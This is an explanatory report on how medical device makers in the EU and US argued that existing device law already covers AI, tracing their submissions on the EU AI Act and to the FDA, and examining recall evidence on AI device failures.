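# How established industries use existing compliance rules to shape AI regulation

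## What does it mean to say that existing rules already cover AI?

Governments regulate firms through two kinds of law. Sectoral law deals with one industry or one type of product. The EU, for example, has separate rules for medical devices, banks and the approval of cars. Horizontal law applies one set of rules across industries, as data protection law does. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is horizontal. It regulates artificial intelligence in almost every industry, including those that already have a sectoral regulator.

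Many medical device makers, banks, insurers, car makers and machinery firms have argued to lawmakers that the law they already follow covers AI, so they need no second set of rules. Where lawmakers agree, the industry gets an exemption, here meaning any provision that frees a sector from all or part of an AI law. Whether an exemption is wise depends a good deal on what "covers" means.

### One product under two laws

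Suppose a firm sells software that marks possible lung cancers on chest CT scans, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. In the EU, this software is a medical device regulated under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR). A related regulation from the same year, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood.

Whether the MDR applies depends on the software's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares. If the firm had sold the same code as a teaching aid for medical students, device law would not apply. The AI Act uses the same concept. Its definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text, ties intended purpose to what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

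Before selling a device, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets its legal requirements. Makers of simple devices such as wheelchairs do this themselves. Software that informs a diagnosis normally has to go through a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to do these assessments. The notified body reviews the technical file and the clinical evidence, audits the firm's quality system, and issues a certificate if the device meets the requirements. After the sale, the firm must keep monitoring the device and report serious incidents to the authorities. These steps are the same whether the software uses hand-written rules or a neural network.

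The AI Act is linked to this procedure through Article 6(1). Under that article, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* shows, an AI system is high-risk if (1) it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, and (2) that law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product. The chest-scan tool meets both conditions. High-risk status brings duties on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, here the hospital.

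The second condition gives sectoral law a lot of power over which products count as high-risk under the AI Act. If lawmakers let makers of diagnostic software assess their own products, that software would also drop out of the Article 6(1) category, without any change to the AI Act. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that high-risk status under the AI Act does not, in turn, push a device into a higher risk class under the MDR.

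(There is a second route to high-risk status, through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people for credit. Banks and insurers mostly meet the Act by that route, since Annex I is a list of product laws.)

For a regulated manufacturer, the most important distinction in the Act is between the two sections of Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* currently lists eleven laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Section B lists nine, on cars, motorcycles, farm vehicles, ships' equipment, railways, aviation and machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

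Both laws apply to a Section A product, but the maker goes through one procedure. Under Article 43(3), the chest-scan firm follows the MDR's conformity assessment, and the notified body checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment. Article 17(3) also lets the firm include the Act's quality-management duties in its existing quality system.

Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to a Section B product that would count as high-risk. Article 6(1) sets out the test for classifying a product as high-risk. Article 60a lets member states permit trials in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other laws, with some transitional and review provisions. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised testing schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, apply only to the extent that the sectoral law has incorporated the AI Act's high-risk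 requirements.

That list omits the duties on data, human oversight and accuracy, which apply to a Section B product only if someone writes them into the sectoral law. In aviation, for instance, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain technical rules, but a drone maker has no duties under that provision until the Commission acts. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes Section A as a dual-compliance model and Section B as one in which sector-specific law is paramount. Had lawmakers put medical devices in Section B, the chest-scan firm would have no high-risk duties beyond whatever the MDR contained.

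### How industries ask, and what they can get

Much of the evidence about what industries wanted comes from consultation submissions. These are non-binding written statements that companies, trade associations, charities and private individuals send to a government body in response to a call for comments. In EU lawmaking, they can send them at several stages. The Commission consulted on a white paper on AI in 2020, before any legal text existed, and collected feedback again in 2021 on its proposal for the Act, while the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states) were starting to work on amendments.

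Industries keep making requests after a law passes. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and according to the law firm Osborne Clarke it took comments until 23 July. Although guidelines cannot change the Act, they can affect how authorities read a phrase like "safety component". The 2026 amendments cite stakeholder consultations as one reason for simplifying the rules. A submission is good evidence of what an industry requested and the reasons it was willing to give in public. It is much weaker evidence of why lawmakers acted, and it cannot show that the older law works.

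An industry can obtain anything from a complete exemption to a few extra months to comply. The AI Act fully excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Section B comes close to excluding cars and trains, but sectoral law can still impose the AI duties on them.

Deemed compliance is a clause that treats a firm as meeting an AI duty because it meets a comparable duty under sectoral law. Banks have one. Every provider of high-risk AI must run a quality management system, but under the fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 17* a financial institution fulfils most of that duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Lawmakers held back three items: risk management, monitoring after release, and the reporting of serious incidents. For the rest, the clause presumes equivalence, and nobody has to check whether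 a particular bank's governance manual has anything useful in it about training data. The 2026 amendments added a similar clause on cybersecurity for products that satisfy the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. (The chest-scan firm gains nothing from that one, because the Cyber Resilience Act leaves medical devices out.)

Lawmakers can also postpone the argument over overlapping duties by creating a power to limit them later. Article 2(13), also added in 2026, allows the Commission to limit specific duties for high-risk products under Section A where sectoral law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection" and the limit does not reduce the Act's overall protection. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a power delegated to it by the Parliament and the Council. Either body can block such an act within three months.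 This exemption is more demanding than the one for Section B, because Article 2(2) contains no equivalence test.

Lawmakers can also exempt products less visibly, by narrowing what the law counts as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council redefined "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety. Software that reduces a CT scanner's electricity use would probably now be exempt. The definition still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, such as software that sets the scanner's radiation dose. The change does little for the chest-scan tool, whose classification never depended on being a component because it is a product in its own right. How much the exemption helps an industry will depend on how authorities apply "solely".

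The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under a grace period in Article 111(2), if the chest-scan firm lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The extra year could therefore exempt some products for the life of the model, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

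### Three claims that people run together

Someone who tells a parliament that existing rules cover AI may mean that existing law applies to AI, that it is sufficient for AI, or that authorities should enforce AI duties through existing law. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Existing law usually does apply to AI, and this is easy to show. The MDR applies to the chest-scan tool, and a bank that lends unlawfully cannot excuse itself by blaming a model. But a rule can apply to a product without addressing the way the product goes wrong, just as a speed limit applies to drunk drivers without addressing their drinking.

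The claim that existing rules are sufficient would justify dropping the AI duties, but EU institutions have mostly rejected it. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says existing legislation gives some protection but not enough for the specific challenges of AI. MDCG (2025), the coordination group of national medical device authorities, wrote in guidance that the MDR and IVDR "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The recitals of the 2026 amendments (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) list such risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency. They also describe the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it.

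This is not conclusive, because the Commission proposed the AI Act and has reason to think it necessary. Industry can also reasonably respond to the word "explicitly" in the guidance that a general duty to reduce risk can cover a biased model without mentioning bias, just as it can cover a badly insulated wire without mentioning wires. Lawmakers partly accepted that argument when they wrote Article 2(13), which presupposes that sectoral law sometimes protects people as well as the AI Act does. Whether existing rules are sufficient therefore has to be settled separately for each duty, partly by looking at how notified bodies and supervisors use their general powers.

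The claim about enforcement concerns who should check compliance. A person can think the MDR is far too vague about AI and still want the notified body that already knows the chest-scan firm to check the AI duties, rather than a new office. Section A does roughly this. Legislators can also write the AI duties into the sectoral law itself. The sector can then leave the AI Act without losing the protection, if the drafting goes well.

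Each claim has a different implication for exemptions. If existing law merely applies to AI, no exemption follows. If existing law is sufficient, full exclusion or deemed compliance makes sense for the duties it matches. If authorities should enforce AI duties through existing law, those duties should be transferred into that law and remain in force. An industry that argues for enforcement through existing law but receives a full exclusion has gained more than its argument supports.

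### How AI systems fail

Judging whether existing rules are sufficient requires knowing which problems they are supposed to catch. One is biased or unrepresentative data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chest-scan firm tests its tool on 1,000 patients who have lung cancer. The tool finds the cancer in 95% of the 900 patients who resemble those in its training data, but in only 70% of the 100 patients from a group that the data barely included. Overall it finds 925 of 1,000 cancers, or 92.5%, and a buyer who sees only that figure can't tell that the tool works less well for the second group.

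Suppose a hospital buys the tool, and half of its cancer patients belong to the group on which the tool performs worse. The detection rate there is 82.5%. The software is the same and the test was conducted honestly, but the hospital's patients differ from those in the test. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. A new scanner or imaging protocol can also cause it, even years after a sound assessment.

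If many hospitals share that mix of patients and together see 10,000 lung cancers a year, the tool misses 1,750 of them, rather than the 750 its brochure implied. A radiologist's blind spot harms only that radiologist's patients, and colleagues with different blind spots may catch some of the errors, but a widely sold model repeats the same error in the same kind of patient at every hospital that uses it.

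These failures are harder to find because often nobody can establish why a model produced a given output. A radiologist may be unable to tell whether the model marked a spot because of the tissue or because of a label that one make of scanner prints in the corner of the image. The Commission gives the example of hiring, where a rejected applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment if no one can reconstruct the reasons for the decision.

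Users can also rely on the tool too much. A tired radiologist may accept a wrong mark or, probably worse, stop searching the parts of the image where the tool marked nothing. This matters for regulation because makers and regulators often name the human reviewer as the safeguard, and a reviewer who has stopped checking is not a safeguard, however carefully the instructions describe the role.

Finally, software changes after approval. The firm may retrain the model on new scans. If it built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks in many products, that company may update the model. (The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.) Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Small updates are hard to classify when each looks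 harmless but together they produce a different tool.

These problems are not entirely unique to AI. Thermometer readings drift, and people trust autopilots too much. The claim that existing rules cover AI is plausible in large part because quality systems and incident reporting were developed to deal with similar failures. Regulators need to know whether these older methods detect AI failures in time.

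### A yardstick for the sectors

The record of each sector can answer that, if one puts the same questions to every documented failure:

1. Did the rule reach the failure? A duty may cover the product and still miss the problem, as when the maker declares a purpose that keeps the tool out of the strict risk classes, or when a test of overall accuracy hides a weak subgroup.
2. Did the rule prevent the failure, or did someone find it only after harm? A notified body that demands results by patient group before sale has done something quite different from an authority that reads about missed cancers in an incident report.
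3. Did anyone correct it? Correction could mean a retrained model, a recall, a warning to hospitals or compensation. A fine with the tool unchanged hardly counts.
4. Would an AI-specific duty have done better? If the firm ignored a clear existing rule, a second rule on the same point might have changed nothing. If no existing rule required it to examine its training data, a data duty might have changed a lot.

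The last of these questions is the hardest to answer. The AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex I products do not start until August 2028, so for devices, cars and machines the comparison is between a sectoral law with a track record, including failures, and AI duties that nobody has yet tried to enforce. That favours the AI Act. But the sectoral record is also biased in favour of existing rules, because it includes only the failures that somebody noticed, and the sectors with the weakest monitoring will tend to have the fewest on record. A lack of known AI failures in an industry is therefore poor evidence that its rules are catching them, unless there is also some sign that people were looking.

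## What did medical device makers tell lawmakers?

In 2020 the European Commission asked for comments on an inception impact assessment, a short paper that sets out policy options before anyone drafts a law. The options for AI ranged from no new action to voluntary codes and labels to mandatory requirements. MedTech Europe (2020), the European trade association for makers of devices, diagnostics and digital health products, replied in September that existing laws "sufficiently cover the identified risks" of AI with an intended medical purpose. It supported leaving regulated sectors out of a new AI law and asked lawmakers to explicitly exclude products covered by the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR).

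The association wrote that there might be no need for AI legislation unless a gap assessment of the sector revealed a material risk that device law did not address. A gap assessment, or gap analysis, compares known risks or proposed duties with what existing law already requires. That condition made the association's claim testable in principle, but it asked for an explicit exclusion without waiting for the result.

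MedTech Europe made all three claims from the previous section in this submission. It said that device law applies to medical software with or without AI, that this law is sufficient, and that notified bodies and the MDCG should handle enforcement because they understand healthcare.

### The risk-by-risk case

MedTech Europe matched each of the Commission's concerns to something device makers already have to do. Its answers on opacity, software that changes, and faults that appear after sale are the most relevant here.

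On opacity, it replied that every device must go through usability testing, for which the reference standard is IEC 62366. A manufacturer following that standard works out how people might misread or misuse a device, improves the design, and watches representative users try it. Testing the chest-scan tool this way could reveal that radiologists mistake a tentative mark for a confident one, but not why the model made the mark, since the test users can't see that either.

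The association's second answer is better. Device law requires a clinical or performance evaluation, so the manufacturer must show that the software works even if nobody can explain how. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the same basis. But the strength of this answer depends on the quality of the evaluation, and good average results can hide poor results in a subgroup.

The Commission had also suggested that product law assumes a static product, whereas AI can evolve. MedTech Europe responded by pointing to the rules on change management. Manufacturers must assess how a change affects safety, and the passage MedTech Europe cited in Annex VII of the MDR requires notified bodies to have procedures for reviewing changes to approved devices. It said this extends to software that keeps learning in use. The procedure suits a firm that retrains its model and wants to release a new version. It is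 harder to apply to software that adjusts itself separately in each hospital, because there is no obvious point at which the firm would submit a change for review. MedTech Europe said that manufacturers must work with notified bodies to develop such processes and that guidance would help, which suggests that some of them did not yet exist.

The association relied on post-market surveillance to catch faults that appear later. The MDR and IVDR require a surveillance plan suited to the type of device, with periodic safety reports and clinical follow-up. How much this catches depends on what the plan measures, since a plan that mostly counts complaints will not pick up a cancer the tool missed if nobody has noticed the error.

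Risk management underlies all of these answers. Developers typically follow ISO 14971, under which a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and revisits its estimates using information from the field. MedTech Europe also cited IEC 62304, which sets out how firms should plan, test and maintain medical software. Both standards are general enough to apply to a neural network as well as to an infusion pump's control code. That helps the industry's argument, because ISO 14971 allows a firm to treat poor performance in one patient group as a hazard, although the firm must identify that hazard itself.

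This part of the submission has eight headings, including documentation, privacy and cybersecurity, but none is about biased or unrepresentative training data. For data governance and diversity, MedTech Europe referred the Commission to a paper it had written in 2019. The omission is sizeable for an argument that existing rules are sufficient, because unrepresentative data is probably the best-known cause of failure in medical models.

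COCIR (2020), which represents makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT, replied on the same day and took nearly the same position. It considered the MDR and the EU's data protection law together adequate for AI devices and saw no need for new frameworks. It put more emphasis than MedTech Europe on comprehensively assessing existing law before any new measures, and wanted regulators to fill any gaps through existing procedures.

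COCIR also argued that similar applications outside the scope of device law should not face less stringent requirements for trustworthy AI. It may have been thinking of its members' competitors, but the issue also matters to patients. A firm can avoid the MDR with much the same software by not declaring a medical purpose, which is a reason to have some AI rules beyond device law.

COCIR's longer analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021), argued that AI had been used in medical devices "safely and effectively" for a long time, which showed that the legislation was adequate. This conclusion holds only if somebody was looking for failures and if newer systems fail in the same ways as older ones.

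### How the European argument changed

By August 2021 the Commission had published a draft AI Act that covered medical devices, and the industry's main complaint became that the draft was misaligned with existing device rules. MedTech Europe (2021) said the proposed duties were "thematically similar" to those in the MDR and IVDR but differed in detail. It feared that manufacturers would need two certifications from two notified bodies and two sets of technical documentation, though it acknowledged that the Commission did not intend this. It also objected that the draft's broad definition of AI would make most medical software high-risk AI, since most of it already needs review by a notified body.

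The complaint that the two laws differ in detail raises a problem for the earlier claim that device law was sufficient. Where the details differ, the AI Act may require something extra, which would mean device law was not sufficient on that point. Or it may require the same thing in different words, in which case the second duty only adds compliance work. The first can be true of some duties and the second of others.

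MedTech Europe's *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules*, from 2022, described the Act as another regulatory layer on top of a delicate balance. Much of it repeated the worry about misalignment, now including the different risk classes in the two laws. It also argued that an AI duty could make a device less safe. MedTech Europe said that human oversight must not become "undue human interference", because excessive intervention could upset a device's balance of benefit and risk and even cause some devices to malfunction. The document gives no example, but one would be an implanted defibrillator, which would be useless if it had to wait for a cardiologist's approval.

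In June 2023, as Parliament, Council and Commission began negotiating the final text of the AI Act, MedTech Europe and COCIR signed a joint letter with eleven other health organisations, according to Citeline's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?*. The *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023) describes its signatories as ranging from manufacturers to healthcare professionals and patient groups. They backed a European Parliament proposal under which a provider would have fulfilled a high-risk duty if sectoral law already addressed it. Without this or a similar provision, they said, the Act risked imposing one set of rules on the AI component and another on the rest of the device.

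Deemed compliance is a narrower request than the exclusion of 2020, because AI duties with no counterpart in device law would still apply. Its weak point is the word "addressed". The MDR addresses risk management, but it is unclear whether a general duty to reduce risk also addresses the representativeness of training data. The clause could remove most of the AI duties if the manufacturer decides, but it might remove only the duplicate ones if a notified body compares the substance of the AI and device duties.

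The same signatories also objected to the substance of two AI duties. They called the draft's requirement for error-free and complete data neither practicable nor desirable, since real clinical records are often incomplete or inaccurate. They also opposed an absolute requirement for something like a stop button, preferring to rely on trained users who understand the system's limits. Both objections were that the duty was badly designed for medicine, which can be true whether or not the MDR has an equivalent.

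Lawmakers did not give device makers the clause. In March 2024, after Parliament endorsed the final Act, MedTech Europe was fairly warm about the result in its *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024). It thought the rules on data and human oversight had become more realistic, and it welcomed the single conformity assessment and single declaration of conformity. It wanted the Commission to confirm that one set of technical documentation would be enough, and that existing notified bodies could continue under their existing identification numbers. It also complained that the Act did not make clear how far complying with the MDR would count as complying with the AI duties.

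MedTech Europe also identified a more concrete problem. A manufacturer often has to test a device on patients to gather the evidence for its CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The MDR allows these tests without a CE mark. MedTech Europe feared that the AI Act might treat an experimental device as already "put into service" and require the mark before the trial. The manufacturer would then need a CE mark to run the trial that produces the evidence for it. A specific complaint like this deserves more weight than a general one about burdens, because a lawyer can check it against the text and lawmakers can fix the problem without dropping any protection.

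Five days later, COCIR (2024) was more pessimistic, accepting that firms could integrate the AI requirements into the MDR procedure but predicting parallel processes, higher costs and overstretched notified bodies. Its best example was the treatment of updates. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", whereas the MDR uses the term "significant change" and lets notified bodies examine some devices by sampling. If the AI Act's term covers more updates, firms will need more assessments. These would be wasteful if they revealed little, but they might reveal many problems in a model that drifts through many small updates.

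In *Simplification* (2025), the German association BVMed returned to Parliament's idea and asked the Commission to affirm the MDR as *lex specialis*, a specific law that takes precedence over a general one on the same subject. According to BVMed, AI requirements that the MDR did not cover would still have applied under Parliament's clause. BVMed also asked for at least 24 more months, noting that the EU had extended the MDR's own deadlines several times, and said that guidance from 2025 had not settled the problem with clinical trials.

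In December 2025, the Commission then proposed moving the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B and adding AI requirements to the MDR later. BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026) supported this in March, provided that the EU add only the AI requirements that the MDR does not already cover.

MedTech Europe went further in April, while EU institutions were negotiating the 2026 amendments. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026), writing as the association's director for digital health, warned that simplification could "strip away AI-specific obligations" and proposed adding requirements to Annex I of the MDR that explicitly reflect Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's high-risk chapter. Those sections cover classification rules, requirements for systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers.

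In September 2020, the association had asked the EU to keep medical devices out of an AI law, arguing that existing rules were sufficient. It was now asking for the AI rules to go into the device law. Part of the change is surely tactical, since by 2026 the AI Act existed and a full exclusion was harder to get. But the later position is also easier to defend, because it does not depend on the claim that the MDR already deals with every AI risk.

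It has a problem of timing. Olbrechts wrote that devices moved to Section B would remain fully subject to the relevant AI requirements, which would be true only once the MDR contained them. Olbrechts acknowledged this later in the article, agreeing with critics that there could be a period in which neither regime clearly applied, and asked the Commission to set requirements quickly with clear dates. (Lawmakers ultimately left medical devices in Section A.)

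The table sorts the main European documents by two of the three claims. It omits the claim that device law applies to AI, because all of the documents accept it.

| Document | Is device law sufficient? | Should existing bodies and procedures enforce AI duties? |
|---|---|---|
| MedTech Europe, September 2020 | Yes, unless a gap assessment shows otherwise | Yes |
| COCIR, September 2020 | Yes, together with data protection law | Yes, if gaps remain |
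| MedTech Europe, August 2021 | Partly: the duties have similar themes | Implied by the objection to two notified bodies |
| MedTech Europe, 2022 | Largely: the MDR has tailored safety and transparency rules | Implied by the call for alignment |
| *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare*, June 2023 | Yes, for each duty that sectoral law already addresses | Yes |
| MedTech Europe, March 2024 | Partly: wants clarity on what MDR compliance proves | Yes, the main claim |
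| COCIR, March 2024 | Yes, for patient safety | Wants the two systems aligned |
| BVMed, October 2025 | Partly: uncovered AI duties would remain | Yes |
| BVMed, March 2026 | Partly: the EU should add what is missing | Yes, through the MDR |
| Olbrechts, April 2026 | No longer the basis of the argument | Yes, with the AI duties written into the MDR |

### What AdvaMed told Congress and the FDA

Congress has not passed a counterpart to the AI Act, so American device makers have had no general AI law to seek exemption from. They have instead argued about whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, needs new powers or requirements, and whether any other body should have a role.

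AdvaMed, the industry's largest trade association, set out its position for members of Congress in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025). It said that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices over 25 years using the same review processes as for other devices. According to AdvaMed, that review already considers data quality, unwanted bias and performance in the intended patients, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting after sale. It therefore wanted the FDA to remain the "sole regulator" of the safety and effectiveness of AI devices.

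Its best evidence that the system can adapt is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in its original application which changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the firm can make those changes without a new submission. This is a more specific answer to evolving software than the one MedTech Europe gave in 2020, because the regulator reviews the changes in advance. But the older law lacked such a rule, and Congress had to add it in 2022.

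AdvaMed opposed sending devices to third-party assurance laboratories, which the FDA and others were exploring as a way to monitor AI performance. It said the laboratories might lack the context to judge a particular device, could expose confidential information, and would at best duplicate the FDA's work. The objection about context is fair, but it does less to address the worry that manufacturers would otherwise check their own devices.

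AdvaMed applied the same reasoning to the FDA's own draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025). It said the draft did not fully acknowledge existing rules on risk management and quality systems, and wanted the FDA to limit the guidance to deep learning. The American College of Radiology was concerned that the draft was too lenient, because it encouraged monitoring after sale without requiring it.

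That disagreement sharpened when the FDA asked how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, AdvaMed replied that the answer was "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" but to use existing quality systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another trade group, listed the clauses of ISO 13485, the quality standard for devices, that cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement.

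As MedTech Dive reported, the same group suggested that locked models, which do not change on their own after release, may carry lower risk and not need monitoring after sale. This is one of the weaker arguments in the American record, because distribution shift can make a locked model less accurate too, and a system that looks for software changes will not detect the decline.

Hospitals had been on AdvaMed's side at first. Eglovitch (2024), in *Groups tell Congress FDA does not need a new regulatory framework*, reported that both AdvaMed and the American Hospital Association (AHA) told a member of the House that the FDA's framework could accommodate AI. In a later letter to the FDA, though, AHA wrote that bias, hallucinations and model drift were "not yet fully accounted for" in device frameworks. The two positions are compatible if a framework can accommodate AI without yet being sufficient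 for it. The AHA wanted incident reports to record AI-specific problems, because the existing form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for a model that has drifted. (It also wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, which would spare its members the work.)

The industry isn't unanimous either. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI* (2025) reported that at a House hearing in September 2025, Andrew Ibrahim of the health technology company Viz.ai sympathized with the FDA, which had to evaluate a technology it was "not really designed to evaluate right now".

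In a later letter to the federal health department, AdvaMed counted more than 1,300 authorised AI devices as of December 2025 and again stressed that the FDA should be the devices' only federal regulator. But it wanted the FDA to distinguish complex AI from traditional machine learning, so that established products would not face unnecessary requirements.

The argument from experience is weaker for generative AI. In its 2025 roadmap, AdvaMed wanted the FDA to review generative devices under existing risk-based frameworks, but noted that the agency had not yet authorised any. The record of 1,000 authorised devices therefore offers little evidence about generative ones. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) said generative devices may bring risks that traditional software and other AI devices do not.

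The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, has device manufacturers among its members. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supported assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, though it wanted the FDA to refine the scheme. So at least some of the industry's representatives accept that generative devices need a new way of assessing risk, provided that the FDA applies it.

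### How good is the case?

The most persuasive part of the device makers' argument is that the risk from medical AI is clinical, and nobody can judge it from the model alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chest-scan tool reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. On a sensitive setting, it finds 95 cancers and wrongly marks 900 healthy patients. On a stricter setting, it finds 90 and wrongly marks 200. The stricter setting is more accurate overall, at 97.9% against about 91%.

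A hospital might still reasonably prefer the sensitive setting, which finds five more cancers but also raises 700 more false alarms. The choice depends on whether a false alarm leads to a second scan or a lung biopsy, how treatable the extra cancers are, and what radiologists would have found unaided. An assessor who knew machine learning but no medicine could easily recommend the wrong setting. COCIR made a related point in 2020 when it asked regulators to consider the risk of not using an AI system, since keeping a good tool off the market also harms patients.

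This is a strong reason to have one assessor examine the whole device, but that assessor could also ask for results by patient group and weigh them clinically, so it doesn't justify leaving out a duty on training data. The argument supports enforcement through existing law, but industry documents have often used it as though it also showed that existing law is sufficient.

The argument about duplicate paperwork is right where the second file contains the same tests as the first. Olbrechts gave the example of AI software that detects cancer in pathology samples, whose maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR. Olbrechts said a separate pathway for the AI component would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". That is plausible if regulators would be reviewing the same clinical study again, but much less so if they would be reviewing for the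 first time how the firm chose its training data. The final Act also lets firms use one procedure, so the cost depends heavily on how authorities and standards bodies apply it. Neither Olbrechts nor COCIR, in its 2024 statement, estimated that cost.

There is also a shortage of people who can do the assessments. BVMed counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR in 2025, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software, and argued that making them complete a full new designation procedure for AI would cause delay for little benefit. If certificates run late, hospitals may lose devices that work. Olbrechts conceded that the specialist skills needed for AI are "not uniformly present" across these bodies, and called for investment and AI-specific criteria for designating them. A notified body authorised to assess software may not be able to spot an unrepresentative dataset, and waiving the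 new procedure for all 51 would remove the check for that ability.

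## Does medical device law catch the ways medical AI fails?

Device makers told lawmakers that clinical evaluation, risk management and monitoring after sale would catch the failures of medical AI. Most of the evidence on whether these measures do so is American, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, along with summary reports and a recall database. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) catches these failures.

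The two systems also have different requirements. About 97% of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a firm shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial on patients. A device cleared on little evidence can then serve as the comparison for the next one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an August 2026 article, describes gaps in evidence spreading through chains of such comparisons. The MDR requires a clinical evaluation of every device, though a manufacturer can sometimes base it on existing data. Weaknesses in the American record therefore suggest that the MDR could have similar ones, but do not prove that it does.

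### What recalls reveal

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events, and loss or delay of function for another 44.

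About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This compares only timing, so it doesn't mean that manufacturers recall AI devices twice as often. It may also exaggerate the problem, because many AI devices are so new that any recall so far has to be early. The study's survival estimates, which allow for the devices' different ages, show a milder pattern, with about 3.4% of devices recalled in their first year and another 3.1% over the next two years.

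The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, which suggests the check before sale lets some weak products through. The odds were also 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest investors may push these companies to launch quickly. But big companies may also just sell more units, so more customers can report a fault.

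A later study makes the link between clinical evidence and recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. Much of that gap disappeared after they adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no safety reports, the modelled chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

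Hardware had the largest association with recalls in that model. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, against 2.1% of standalone software, so equipment may have caused many of the recalls. The chest-scan tool is standalone software, so it looks fairly safe on these figures. Its actual safety is hard to know, because software firms can often fix faults with updates that nobody labels recalls, and Lee and colleagues had no way to count those.

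Problems with how people used the devices were also common. Ren and colleagues found reports of them for 31 devices, 12 of which manufacturers had recalled. MedTech Europe had offered usability testing as its answer to opacity, but these cases suggest that testing does not anticipate everything that happens in a hospital. Some of the problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike the original ones (distribution shift), but the reporting code does not distinguish these from problems caused by a confusing screen.

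Recall and adverse event data give some support to COCIR's claim of a good safety record. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered devices cleared up to July 2023 and found recalls for 5.8% and adverse event reports for 5.2%, both lower than the rates for 510(k) devices without AI. More than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices had serious recalls over a decade, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. These comparisons somewhat favor software, however, because a broken implant tends to be noticed, whereas a cancer that a tool missed may be mistaken for one that nobody could have seen.

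By the standard in the first section, device law reached these failures, because a recall is a device-law procedure. But it did not prevent them, and correction was often slow. When Lee and colleagues stopped counting, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

### Results by patient group

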